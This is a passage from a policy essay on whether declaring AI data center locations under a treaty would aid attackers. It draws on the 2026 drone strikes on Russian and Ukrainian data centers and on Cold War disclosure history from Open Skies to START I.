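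Ukraine answered in October with strikes on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Drones hit its data centers in Sasovo on 8 October, in Kaluga on 9 October and near Vladimir on 11 October. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, reports that the Sasovo and Vladimir centers stopped working entirely and the Kaluga center lost part of its equipment. Russians could not reliably call a taxi, pay for things or check their email, partly because many other companies kept their data with Yandex. Later that month Ukraine hit sites linked to Sberbank, the social network VKontakte and Russia's tax service. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) describes Russian companies looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, and a decree by President Vladimir Putin that requires private data centers to reserve 10%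 of their capacity for possible state use.

In November Yandex told customers that it could not restore 2.84% of their data, according to *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* in Tom's Hardware. The attacks continued on the night of 2 December, when Russian drones hit a data center in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The extent of the damage was still unknown when the Russian technology site CNews reported the strike in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ*.

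### Did public information guide the strikes?

The attackers found all these sites without a treaty declaration, and some of the sites had been discussed publicly. Yandex described its Sasovo site as its largest, and in 2022 the regional governor spoke publicly of the tens of thousands of servers there. Yandex's website also described its three supercomputers, and the Council on Foreign Relations cites those pages in saying that the machines used Nvidia's A100 chips and stood in data centers that Ukraine struck. Since the locations were already known, declaring them to an international body would probably have made little difference to the attacks.

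The attackers may not have relied on public information. A government at war also has satellites, agents and intercepted communications, and none of the reports explains how Iran, Russia or Ukraine located a particular building. Even the intended target is sometimes uncertain. The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool manufacturer that supplies Russia's defense industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* does not establish whether the drones were meant for the data center, the plant or both. *Росія боїться ударів по дата-центрах*, from the Ukrainian outlet TSN, reports that a Ukrainian official, Andriy Kovalenko, later said Ukraine's forces had struck the data center. The strikes on two more Yandex sites within three days make it likely that the data center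 was at least part of the target.

The attackers gave reasons for choosing data centers. Iran pointed to the companies' American shareholders and their alleged help to the US military. Russia's defense ministry said individual sites handled Ukrainian intelligence data and satellite images, carried internet traffic for Ukraine's defense ministry, or provided international communications for its security services. Ukraine called its strikes on Yandex retaliation for Russian attacks on similar targets, and *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (Feoktistov, 2026) also describes them that way. But Politico, as summarized in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, reported that Ukraine meant to disrupt military planning and communications.

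Russia's claims are the most specific. If they are true, they probably rest on intelligence, because data center operators do not usually announce that they work for a spy agency. But the claims may also be excuses. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, told Politico that a data center is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military operations and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. An attacker therefore has good reason to claim that a building served the enemy's army, whatever the attacker knew before the strike.

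The reports are also a biased sample. They cover the sites that attackers found and hit, and leave out any data center that escaped because attackers didn't know where it was. So even if every site in the reports had a page on its owner's website, that would not show that secrecy is useless.

These attackers also had a simpler task than a state attempting preventive sabotage. A government that wants to disrupt payments, punish an enemy or frighten investors can attack almost any large cloud site, while one that wants to stop a decisive AI model has to hit the right site at the right time. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes on Yandex to have minimal effect on the global AI race, since Russia is years behind the leaders. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect, but much weaker evidence of what an attacker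 could do with a training schedule or a staff list, because nothing suggests that any of these attackers needed one.

### What stays hidden

Without a disclosure, outsiders can generally learn about an AI program's buildings but not about the work inside them. This division is rough, and it applies to large sites in countries with an active press and public records.

| Fact | What outsiders can often learn | What usually stays hidden |
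|---|---|---|
| Location | Address of a large site | Small sites and equipment that has recently moved |
| Size | Floor area and progress of construction | Current arrangement of the equipment inside |
| Power | Approximate capacity, or an exact figure from a utility | How much the site is using at a given time |
| Chips | Whatever the company announces | Number and type actually installed |
| Use | Owner and perhaps a main customer | Which site runs which model |
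| Schedule | Promised opening date | Start and end of a training run |
| Staff | Names on published research | Who is responsible for which run, and where they work |
| Spare parts | General shortages in the market | What the program has in stock |

Even reports of visible facts can be unreliable. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* ranks the Yandex site in Kaluga, with 1.4 million square feet and 63 megawatts, as the largest in the country, but TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing* (2026) gives that rank to a Sberbank site in the Saratov region. According to The Kyiv Independent, Yandex itself describes Sasovo, not Kaluga, as its largest data center. The rankings may use different measures of size, or some may be wrong. An official register would settle the matter, so even a declaration of well-known facts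 can help an attacker who has to choose among sites.

From outside, a data center's importance is harder to judge than its size. In October Russia's digital ministry sent companies recommendations for protecting data centers, ranging from nets and camouflage to building underground. The recommendations classify sites as strategic, economic or corporate. Those categories are now public, but a list showing each site's category would help an attacker far more than a list of addresses.

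An operator may also have to reveal how much damage an attack has done. Yandex's cloud division reported problems at Sasovo during the night of the strike and advised customers to move some of their work elsewhere. AWS published the state of its recovery zone by zone. Customers needed these notices, but an attacker could read them too. A data center that only trains AI models has no outside customers to warn, so its owner could keep quiet about the damage. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) cites experts who thought that repairs in Russia might take months or years. The repair time depends on what equipment the companies had in store and what they could import despite sanctions.

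Companies can also hide facts that were once visible. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the October strikes to set back Russian AI because Yandex would struggle to replace its Nvidia chips. Later that month, Yandex said that all three supercomputers had survived undamaged and that it was moving them to new sites, according to UA.News' *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks*. Yandex had reason to play down its losses, but if its account is true, the old web pages now give the wrong location, and anyone looking for the machines has to start again. Yandex has also opened a new cloud zone without saying where it is.

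The Russian outlet Verstka found that Yandex's map service blurred four of the company's data centers. RBC-Ukraine notes in *"Яндекс" приховав на картах дата-центри у чотирьох областях РФ* that nobody knows when the blurring began. Blurring a building achieves very little if other companies' satellites have already photographed it. Moving the equipment is much more effective, and the UAE's reported plan to disperse its campus could have a similar effect if the smaller sites are less conspicuous.

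Declaring the location of equipment is harmless only while it stays in a large, well-known building. If Yandex had to list its supercomputers in a register of the kind proposed for AI treaties, the entry for Sasovo would have given attackers almost no new information in September, but the next update would have given a rival the new address. Attacks push companies toward smaller, less visible sites, which are harder for a suspicious rival to monitor from above. The rival then has more reason to ask for a declaration, while the owner becomes more likely to refuse.

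### Should the public know more about data centers?

Well before the strikes, Americans were arguing about how much companies should have to reveal about data centers. AI Now Institute wants local governments to ban non-disclosure agreements and reject applications that do not name every company involved. It also wants state and federal agencies to publish monthly figures for each site's water and electricity use, with details of jobs, noise, emissions and tax relief. Without this information, residents cannot judge whether a project will raise their bills or drain their water supply. Some local governments have acted on similar concerns. Tucson, Arizona, requires all documents on a data center project to be public for 90 days before any public meeting. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to back a $30 billion project because they could not identify its owner.

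Developers usually defend secrecy on commercial grounds, saying that openness would inform competitors and weaken their own position when they negotiate tax incentives. In Oregon, a dispute over a Google data center's water use went to court, where the argument for withholding the records was that they contained trade secrets. Drone attacks in the Gulf do not strengthen these arguments, because they are not about security.

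Still, there is a security case for saying less. In Stokel-Walker's article, Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, suggests hindering aerial reconnaissance with nets or screens. Hiding equipment under a net would make little sense if the operator also published a plan of it. Public records also help armed groups that have no satellites or spies. But the largest sites are very hard to conceal from a state, and secrecy about them mostly keeps information from neighbors, journalists and local officials.

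*Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) treats attacks in the Gulf and local opposition in the United States as parts of the same problem, which is that companies assumed they could build quickly and answer for the consequences later. The center recommends mandatory disclosure of electricity use, among other rules, and argues that infrastructure with more political legitimacy is harder to undermine. Legitimacy does not defend a data center against drones, though it may help against legislation such as the moratorium on large data centers that the lower house of Maine's legislature passed in April.

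The two sides conflict less than it may seem, because residents mostly want different facts from the ones a saboteur lacks. A family worried about noise or water does not need to know which model a site is training, when the run will end or which engineer is in charge. Disclosing annual water use or the value of a tax break would add very little to what a foreign government already knows. Monthly electricity figures are more sensitive because a long rise in use at one site might indicate a large training run, although the figures would be published too late to be much use against a short one.

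The clearest conflict is over disclosing the names of a data center's users. AI Now Institute wants them listed in a federal register because an Amazon building may serve firms whose work residents oppose, such as Palantir, a contractor to the US immigration authorities. Such a list would hardly help an attacker choose a target if the site is a cloud data center with thousands of customers, but if the only tenant is an AI developer, a rival could learn from it whose models run there.

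## Why did the Soviet Union treat overflights and inspections as help with targeting?

Declaring the address of a large data center gives away very little, but a disclosure about Soviet forces in 1955 would have given the United States much new information for targeting. No satellites existed yet, foreigners could not travel freely in the Soviet Union, and American officials knew little about its bases. Soviet leaders rejected the best-known offer of mutual disclosure in the Cold War, saying it would serve American intelligence.

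### Eisenhower's offer

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the British, French and Soviet leaders, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and photograph each other's territory from the air. The plan became known as Open Skies, a name also given to a 1992 treaty. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that evening that the proposal had surprised the British and French (*Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, 1955). The American delegation had discussed it at length the day before. One participant recalled that nobody had argued against it (Office of the Historian, *July 20, 1955*, 1955).

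The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, indicated that his government would study the idea. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader and the more powerful of the two, rejected it at the buffet afterwards. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, took notes, and his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the exchange would only confirm the fragmentary information that both intelligence services already had. He thought the way to reduce tension was to cut armaments, and Eisenhower's plan would leave them as they were and might even let them grow.

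Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defense minister, said that as a military man he agreed. Eisenhower told him that during the war he would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime, and Eisenhower answered that in peacetime such knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack. But Eisenhower's example supported Khrushchev's case at least as much as his own, because a photograph of an airfield taken in peacetime is still useful on the first day of a war.

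Khrushchev was willing to accept some kinds of inspection. He asked Eisenhower to agree to a Soviet plan of 10 May, which would have placed inspectors at ports and airports to reveal any forward movement of forces. Eisenhower thought it needed too many inspectors, but offered to accept it if the Soviets accepted his own plan, and got no answer. An observer at a port can warn of an invasion without learning where the bombers are kept, so the Soviet plan would have given some reassurance while revealing far less targeting information than Eisenhower's.

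### What Washington hoped to gain

A week after the summit, Eisenhower and his advisers privately discussed the offer. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Dulles argued that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping destruction by a retaliatory blow, so the plan could prevent nuclear war by making surprise attack impossible. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson added that it would reduce fear, because states would know where potential enemy forces were.

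Nobody in the published minutes spoke of choosing targets, but Wilson felt safer for the same reason that Khrushchev felt exposed. Senator William Knowland also worried that hundreds of Soviet planes on "peaceful" reconnaissance could drop nuclear bombs on the United States at the same moment. Dulles replied that the plan might need only a few aircraft. Eisenhower confirmed that the exchange would not include nuclear weapon designs.

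The intelligence services wanted the photographs. Around this time CIA director Allen Dulles, Park Armstrong and colleagues wrote in *Memorandum by the Intelligence Advisory Committee* that aerial reconnaissance was the most practicable additional way to fill the gaps in what they knew about the Soviet Union. The historical study *Open Skies* describes the offer as both a test of whether the Soviets were serious about disarmament and an attempt to reduce the secrecy around their military. Eisenhower had also approved development of the U-2, a spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union without permission in July 1956.

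Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a congressional subcommittee in 1956 that the plan would not stop every surprise attack, according to Papers Past's *Arms Control Prospects*, a newspaper report. American officers also weighed disclosures much as Khrushchev did. When the two countries considered exchanging military visits, the Air Force chief, Nathan Twining, wrote in *Report From the Chief of Staff of the United States Air Force* that the Soviets would undoubtedly gain useful knowledge from visiting the United States.

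### The dispute up to 1963

Washington submitted a detailed version of Open Skies to a United Nations subcommittee in August 1955, and Moscow rejected it. Bulganin explained his objections in a letter in September. In October the Americans offered to extend the plan to other countries, including American bases there, but the Soviets refused again, according to an Eisenhower Library document that the human rights group ICAAD has put online. Those bases mattered because they put American bombers closer to Soviet territory. In December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to confidence-building measures, and named both Eisenhower's plan and Bulganin's ground inspection as examples. Bulganin rejected aerial inspection again in February 1956, according to the same document.

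The Soviet position then softened a little. In November 1956 the Soviet government said it would consider aerial photography within about 800 kilometers of the line between the two alliances in Europe, a zone that included very little Soviet territory. In 1958 experts from ten countries met in Geneva to discuss surprise attack. The Western delegations wanted to study how observers could detect preparations for an attack, while the Soviet delegation wanted to combine observation with cuts in forces and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The conference ended without an agreement.

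The Soviet Union stated its view most clearly on 20 September 1961, when negotiators John McCloy and Valerian Zorin issued joint principles for general disarmament. McCloy wanted inspectors to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. Zorin replied that his government accepted control over disarmament but not control over armaments, which he said would amount to legalized espionage. The distinction makes sense for a state that fears attack, because inspectors who count its remaining bombers learn where to find them, while watching a crew scrap a bomber reveals nothing useful to an attacker.

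By early 1963 the Soviets were offering to let foreign inspectors visit the sites of suspicious tremors three times a year to check for secret nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted seven visits. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. Each side could check the remaining bans with its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means, so neither had to admit inspectors.

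### How good was the Soviet argument?

What Khrushchev said at the buffet was only part of a longer argument, which needs four premises:

1. The Soviet Union was much weaker than the United States in long-range weapons.
2. The Americans did not know where its few bombers and missiles were.
3. Their ignorance protected those weapons from a surprise attack.
4. Inspection before disarmament would remove this protection.

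Khrushchev could hardly state the first premise, because for much of this period he was claiming the opposite. The Soviet Union did lag, though, in weapons that could reach the other superpower. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*. The American Prospect (1994) gives the United States 185 ICBMs at the time. That is probably too high, because an official count from that September lists 189 ballistic missiles of all kinds, 110 of them submarine missiles or shorter-range Jupiters. The American lead was still large, and it was larger in bombers. But the same intelligence estimate put 250 to 300 medium-range launchers in the Soviet Union, most of them within reach of western Europe, so the country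 was far from defenseless.

The secrecy was real but incomplete. Khrushchev admitted in 1955 that the Americans had some information, and by 1961 the Americans believed they knew the bases of nearly all the Soviet long-range bombers. Missile sites were harder to find. Soviet planners put them in woods, which hid them from people on the ground but not from cameras overhead, and analysts noticed that the sites closely resembled installations at the missile test ranges. Analysts had previously suspected only three of the five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes in the September estimate.

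Secrecy mattered because these missiles had little chance of surviving an attacker who knew where they were. Their sites were "soft", meaning that they had no hardened shelter against a nearby nuclear explosion, and the missiles were slow to launch. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) records that General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President John F. Kennedy that a fueled missile with an alert crew could launch in 5 to 10 minutes, but one on routine standby might need up to three hours.

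Open Skies would have considerably weakened the protection the Soviet Union got from secrecy. The Americans would have received blueprints as well as photographs, and their pilots would have flown with permission, without the risk of being shot down as a U-2 pilot was in May 1960. The plan was reciprocal, but a list of the other side's bases is more useful to the side with more bombers. The United States might have used its list to disarm the Soviet Union, which in 1955 could not have destroyed enough American bombers to escape retaliation, however well it knew their locations.

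Refusing the plan preserved Soviet secrecy for only about five years, until American satellites ended much of it. The argument also doesn't prove what the Soviet leaders were thinking, because secrecy let them exaggerate their strength, and a government protecting a bluff would have rejected inspection just as firmly as one that feared attack.

### What the cameras found

In 1960 American agencies disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have ready to launch by mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected 50, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200, according to a May 1961 memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*. The higher forecasts supported the belief that the United States would soon face a "missile gap".

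On 21 September 1961, US intelligence agencies reported that new information had caused a "sharp downward revision" in their estimate of Soviet long-range missile strength (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). They now put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, although Air Force intelligence dissented and put it at about 50. The Soviet Union had apparently built only a few of its cumbersome first missiles and was waiting for a better design.

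Censors removed the source of the new information from the published estimate, but the remaining text shows that coverage of suspected missile areas had improved greatly since mid-1960. That fits the arrival of the CORONA photographic satellites in August 1960. Gresham, writing for a popular history magazine, says the U-2 flights had improved the estimates somewhat, but they became credible only with CORONA and other sources. Even so, the agencies claimed good coverage of just over half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be.

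### The first-strike study

The better count came during a crisis over Berlin. In June 1961 Khrushchev demanded that a German peace treaty changing West Berlin's status be signed by December, and in August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. American officials thought the crisis might lead to war. Their only plan for nuclear war, SIOP-62, called for attacking military sites and cities together, which would have killed an estimated 37% to 54% of the Soviet population.

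Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, thought this was far too much destruction to follow from a ground defeat in Germany. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (5 September 1961), he proposed studying a small surprise attack on the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. This was counterforce targeting, which aims at an opponent's weapons and command posts instead of its cities. Kaysen wrote that it would require "up-to-date, complete information about the target system".

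Kaysen counted 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases on the way to America, and at most 8 ICBM sites, only 4 of which the Americans could then target. With two aiming points for each missile site, the total was 88. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), an Air Force major's summary from the National Security Archive, gives the rest of the arithmetic. The staging bases could wait, which left 62 aiming points for the first wave. In 21 cases one bomber could reach two of them, so 41 bombers would be enough. If a quarter failed to get through, the Air Force would have to send 55. SIOP-62, by contrast, had 1,077 aiming points. Kaysen thought the initial raid might kill fewer than a million people, and probably not much more than half a million.

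Only 16 of the 88 aiming points were missile sites, so most of the list did not depend on the latest discoveries. But the plan did depend on the Soviet Union having so few missiles. If there had been 200, as the Air Force expected, a raid by 41 bombers would have left most of them available for retaliation. Learning that a rival has no large hidden force can help an attacker as much as learning where its targets are.

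Kaysen knew that his list might be wrong. There could be more missile sites than he thought, the Soviets could move bombers to other bases or keep some in the air, and missile submarines might be at sea. Last-minute intelligence might settle some of these doubts, but he estimated that if a few megatons of Soviet weapons survived and were aimed at American cities, they could kill between 5 and 13 million people. The remaining secrecy therefore gave the Soviet Union some protection.

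Kennedy took an interest and asked the military whether a limited first strike was feasible and whether an attack could spare cities, China and eastern Europe. On 11 October Lemnitzer defended the existing plan, which Burr reads as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's idea. Burr adds that Kennedy was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons at all. Khrushchev lifted his deadline on 17 October, when he and Kennedy were already exchanging private letters about Berlin.

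The episode is the best evidence that the Soviet fear was reasonable. Within about a year of the first good satellite photographs, a White House official had drafted a plan of attack that relied on knowing how many weapons the Soviet Union had and where they were. The episode is weaker evidence that information causes attacks, because the president chose to negotiate even though the United States had a large lead, a fairly good list of targets and a serious crisis.

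### The case against secrecy

The Americans argued that secrecy endangered the country that practiced it, because a rival that cannot count its weapons may assume it has a great many. General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, gave Kennedy an example of this reasoning on 20 September 1961, the day of Zorin's letter. According to the minutes in the Office of the Historian's volume, Power said that usable photographs covered only 10% of the Soviet Union and showed 20 ICBM launch pads, so there might be many times more in the other 90%. Lemnitzer and Kennedy's military adviser, Maxwell Taylor, disputed both the figure and the conclusion.

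Power believed the danger of a Soviet surprise attack was greatest then and over the coming year, and he wanted to resume the U-2 flights. He also thought that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first, which the note-taker qualified with "presumably after locating the essential Soviet nuclear targets". Soviet secrecy made Power more afraid and more inclined to attack, but it deprived him of the information he would need to do so. Photographs could have calmed him by showing empty forest, or they could have completed his target list.

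Secrecy also put the Soviet Union at a material disadvantage. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III* says that the inflated estimates gave rise to the idea of a missile gap, which Congress took up. Eisenhower agreed to modest increases in defense spending and sped up some important programs. The Soviet Union thus faced a larger American force, partly because the United States had overestimated Soviet missile strength.

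Soviet leaders were partly to blame for the alarm. A CIA memorandum of September 1961, published by the Office of the Historian, describes how they persistently used propaganda to build an image of great ICBM strength, helped by the country's successes in space. Secrecy without the propaganda might have caused less alarm. Better information does not always calm a rival, however. The evidence that lowered the estimate of Soviet ICBMs also confirmed the large number of missiles aimed at Europe.

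On 21 October 1961 the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech Kennedy had approved that the United States did not have to take Soviet boasts about missiles at face value. Khrushchev learned from the speech that the United States knew his missile force was weaker than he claimed. Many historians include this exposed weakness among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year. If they are right, a state that loses the protection of secrecy may take dangerous steps to replace it, even if nobody attacks.

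### Schelling on weapons that can survive being found

Thomas Schelling analyzed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* when many people still believed in the missile gap. He compared the superpowers to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet in the dark. Neither wants a gunfight, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same. Evidence that neither is preparing to fire could save both, so Schelling took inspection seriously, especially in a crisis.

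But Schelling did not think that counting weapons would by itself make anyone safer. He thought safety depended on whether each side could still retaliate after being attacked first. If both can, neither gains much by attacking first, and even governments that distrust each other can wait. He concluded that measures against surprise attack should above all protect the weapons used for retaliation. That aim seems odd if arms control is understood as a way to get rid of weapons.

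A simple inequality, which is not Schelling's own, shows what this means for disclosure. Suppose a government expects to lose *L*₁ if it strikes first, including the damage from retaliation, *L*₂ if its rival strikes first, and nothing if neither attacks. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability *q*, its expected loss from waiting is *q* × *L*₂, so striking first looks better whenever *q* is greater than *L*₁/*L*₂.

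Suppose *L*₂ is 100, *L*₁ is 60 and *q* is 30%. The expected loss is 30 from waiting and 60 from striking, so the government waits. Inspectors then visit the rival and find no preparations for war, which lowers *q* to 10%. If they also locate all of its unprotected missiles, a first strike could destroy nearly all of them, and *L*₁ might fall to 5. The expected loss is now 10 from waiting and 5 from striking, so the inspection has made an attack more attractive even though it reduced the government's suspicion by two-thirds. If the rival's missiles could survive a strike even after being located, *L*₁ would stay near 60 and the same inspection would make war less likely.

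Overflights and inspections were dangerous for the Soviet Union in 1961 because its missiles stood in the open and took a long time to launch. The United States was by then sending Polaris missiles to sea in submarines, and could have told Moscow how many it had without revealing where they were. A large AI data center is more like a Soviet missile site of 1961 than a submarine, although an attack on it might not provoke the same retaliation.

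## Why did the superpowers later give each other the coordinates of their missiles?

In July 1991, thirty years after Zorin refused to let foreigners inspect the weapons his country kept, the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which allowed such inspections. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States told each other where their missile silos were and exchanged scale drawings of their bases. Khrushchev would probably have called this information a target list, and in a sense it was one, but it had much less targeting value than it would have had in 1955, and the negotiators had taken care over what to leave out.

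### The figures Moscow would not give

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, dates the first consultations to 1964. Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation when the two sides completed START I, thinks that when the two governments promised such talks in 1968, they more or less admitted that the countries with the largest arsenals had the main duty to disarm.

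Soviet diplomats then had to bargain over weapons they were not supposed to describe. At one early session their chairman, Vladimir Semenov, could not remember whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile, and General Nikolai Ogarkov corrected him in front of the Americans. According to The Washington Monthly's *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, Ogarkov later urged a senior American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, since "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues". The American delegate already had this information, so the secrecy kept it from the Soviet Union's own civilian negotiators.

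Former American and Soviet officials later compared their memories at conferences. In a transcript from the National Security Archive, a Soviet participant says that his side never volunteered a figure for its own nuclear arms, but waited for the Americans to offer one and then responded. According to another passage in the archive, Soviet diplomats used the American names for Soviet missiles, and one diplomat came to feel that the Americans knew more than he did. He blamed poor communication between the soldiers and the diplomats, which left him unable to argue when a military expert told him what to accept.

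The first SALT agreement, in 1972, worked around this reticence by stopping both countries from building more ICBM launchers without saying how many either had. SALT II set a numerical ceiling, so each side had to state how many weapons it was starting with. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, published by the American Presidency Project, allows each side 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. On 18 June 1979 the two governments exchanged signed statements of what they had. The American statement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, includes 656 launchers on submarines and 573 heavy bombers. The Soviet statement listed 2,504 launchers and bombers in total, so the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250 to meet the 1981 limit.

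According to Strobe Talbott, an American journalist who wrote a history of the talks, when the Soviet side first supplied such figures, Semenov told the chief American negotiator that he had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history, and added that this might not be a bad thing. The figures disclosed very little, because they were totals without locations and American intelligence had already estimated them closely. The Senate never approved SALT II, though both countries broadly observed it for several years.

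The superpowers began disclosing missile locations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* shows that both governments supplied diagrams of their missile bases, with boundaries and the coordinates of each center. This went far beyond SALT II, but the INF Treaty required both countries to destroy every missile it covered within three years, so the list would be of little lasting use to an attacker. Zorin had also been willing in 1961 to let inspectors watch disarmament. START I was a harder case because each side would keep thousands of nuclear weapons after the exchange.

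### What the 1991 lists contained

The START I data base recorded both sides' forces as of 1 September 1990. It gave the number, type and location of missile launchers and heavy bombers, along with test ranges, factories, storage sites and repair shops. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* (Federation of American Scientists), the official American commentary, notes that the data base covered much of the infrastructure behind the strategic forces, including sites that inspectors had no right to enter. Each government had to update the whole data base every six months and report most changes within five days. Inspectors could check the updates at up to 15 sites a year.

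The negotiators argued over how exact the coordinates should be. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* sets the general rule that both sides give latitude and longitude to the nearest minute, a sixtieth of a degree. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometers, so rounding can misplace a silo by more than 900 meters to the north or south. The official explanation, available from the Federation of American Scientists, is that the Soviet side worried that more precise coordinates might have military value. The INF lists had given some positions to the second, which is about 31 meters of latitude.

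Inspectors only had to know which silo an entry referred to, and coordinates rounded to the minute were usually enough for that. If two similar sites were too close together for the other side to tell apart, it could ask for help, and the owner then had 15 days to explain the difference or supply the seconds. The rounding probably did little to protect silos, since American satellites could measure their positions without Soviet help.

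The site diagrams were more revealing. They showed the boundaries, main roads and rail entrances of each base, and every building large enough to hold a declared weapon. They also had to mark the entrances and outlines of any such structures underground, which might not have been visible in satellite images. But the negotiators made exceptions. Diagrams of rail bases left out the buildings that stored warheads. Submarines under repair were listed at their home port, because inspectors who followed them into a naval shipyard would have seen sensitive equipment.

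The two governments also agreed to keep the coordinates and diagrams from everyone else. *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991) let either side publish the numbers as of September 1990, along with photographs of the weapons, but put coordinates and diagrams under a separate confidential agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements* records that the Soviet Union asked for the confidentiality and the United States did not normally classify the same facts about its own sites.

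The request to hide the missile base from the public made sense on security grounds, even though the United States, the country most likely to attack the base, already had a description of it. The United States had satellites that could find the base, and most other governments and armed groups did not. Habit may also have been part of the reason, as with Ogarkov.

### Why the exchange had become tolerable

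Three things had changed since 1955: each side could already see most of what the other's lists described, enough weapons would survive an attack on everything listed to retaliate, and both sides gave and received about the same amount of information. Each change removed part of the Soviet argument against Open Skies.

By the 1970s photographic satellites regularly passed over both countries. A silo takes many months to dig and needs roads, fences and heavy equipment, so neither side could build many without the other noticing. START I forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites. According to the State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, the treaty also required each side to report a new silo within five days of starting to dig, though satellites would soon have photographed the digging anyway.

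The more important reason was that enough missiles would survive an attack. By 1990 the Soviet Union no longer depended on bombers and a few exposed missile sites. It declared 1,398 deployed ICBMs, of which 321 were on trucks or trains, and 940 missiles on submarines. It kept many of its submarines in port, where they were exposed, but the submarines at sea and the missiles on the move could still have destroyed the United States. Having the complete list of silos would therefore have barely reduced the retaliation an American planner faced.

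The forces were also roughly equal. The Soviet Union declared 2,500 launchers and bombers and the United States 2,246. Neither side could therefore use the other's list in a way that its rival could not match, whereas the United States might have done so in 1955.

These conditions made the exchange safe enough, but its timing probably owes more to Mikhail Gorbachev. Satellites, submarines and rough equality all existed by 1979, when Moscow would give only totals. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending and accepted foreign inspectors before START I was finished. A leader less interested in an agreement could have refused the exchange under the same conditions.

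### How the treaty protected missiles that moved

A truck carrying an ICBM has little armor and survives mainly because an attacker doesn't know where it is. The Soviet Union would have defeated the purpose of building these trucks if it had reported each one's position every day, but if it had reported nothing, the United States could not have been sure how many there were.

START I dealt with this by limiting where the trucks were based but not confining them there. Their base was a restricted area of at most 5 square kilometers, which could hold no more than ten launchers. They could travel within a surrounding deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, about the size of Greece. The United States knew the boundaries of both areas. The missiles were easy to count and hit at their base, but once they dispersed, an attacker had up to 25,000 times as much ground to search.

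The notice required depended on the kind of movement. A country had to give 24 hours' notice before moving a launcher to a different base and name the destination. When it dispersed launchers for an exercise, it had up to 18 hours after the start to report the dispersal, so the missiles could be far from their base before the rival received the message. In a crisis, a government could declare an operational dispersal, which had no limit on size or duration, and suspend notifications and inspections until the dispersal ended.

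That last right mattered because it let each side be open in peacetime without promising to remain open when an attack seemed likely. The risk was that a rival that suddenly stops receiving notices may fear that war is coming. The negotiators evidently thought this less dangerous than forcing a frightened government to choose between breaking the treaty and leaving its missiles where the enemy could find them.

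Several other rules let the two sides count mobile missiles without following them:

- Inspectors could watch the gates of factories that made them, and so knew how many came out.
- Every mobile missile had its own identification number.
- Seven times a year, each side could ask the other to put certain launchers or bombers in the open for satellites to photograph. The owner had 12 hours to prepare, and the display ended 18 hours after the request.
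- Neither side could use concealment to defeat verification, but the rule made an exception for ordinary cover and concealment at ICBM bases and in deployment areas.

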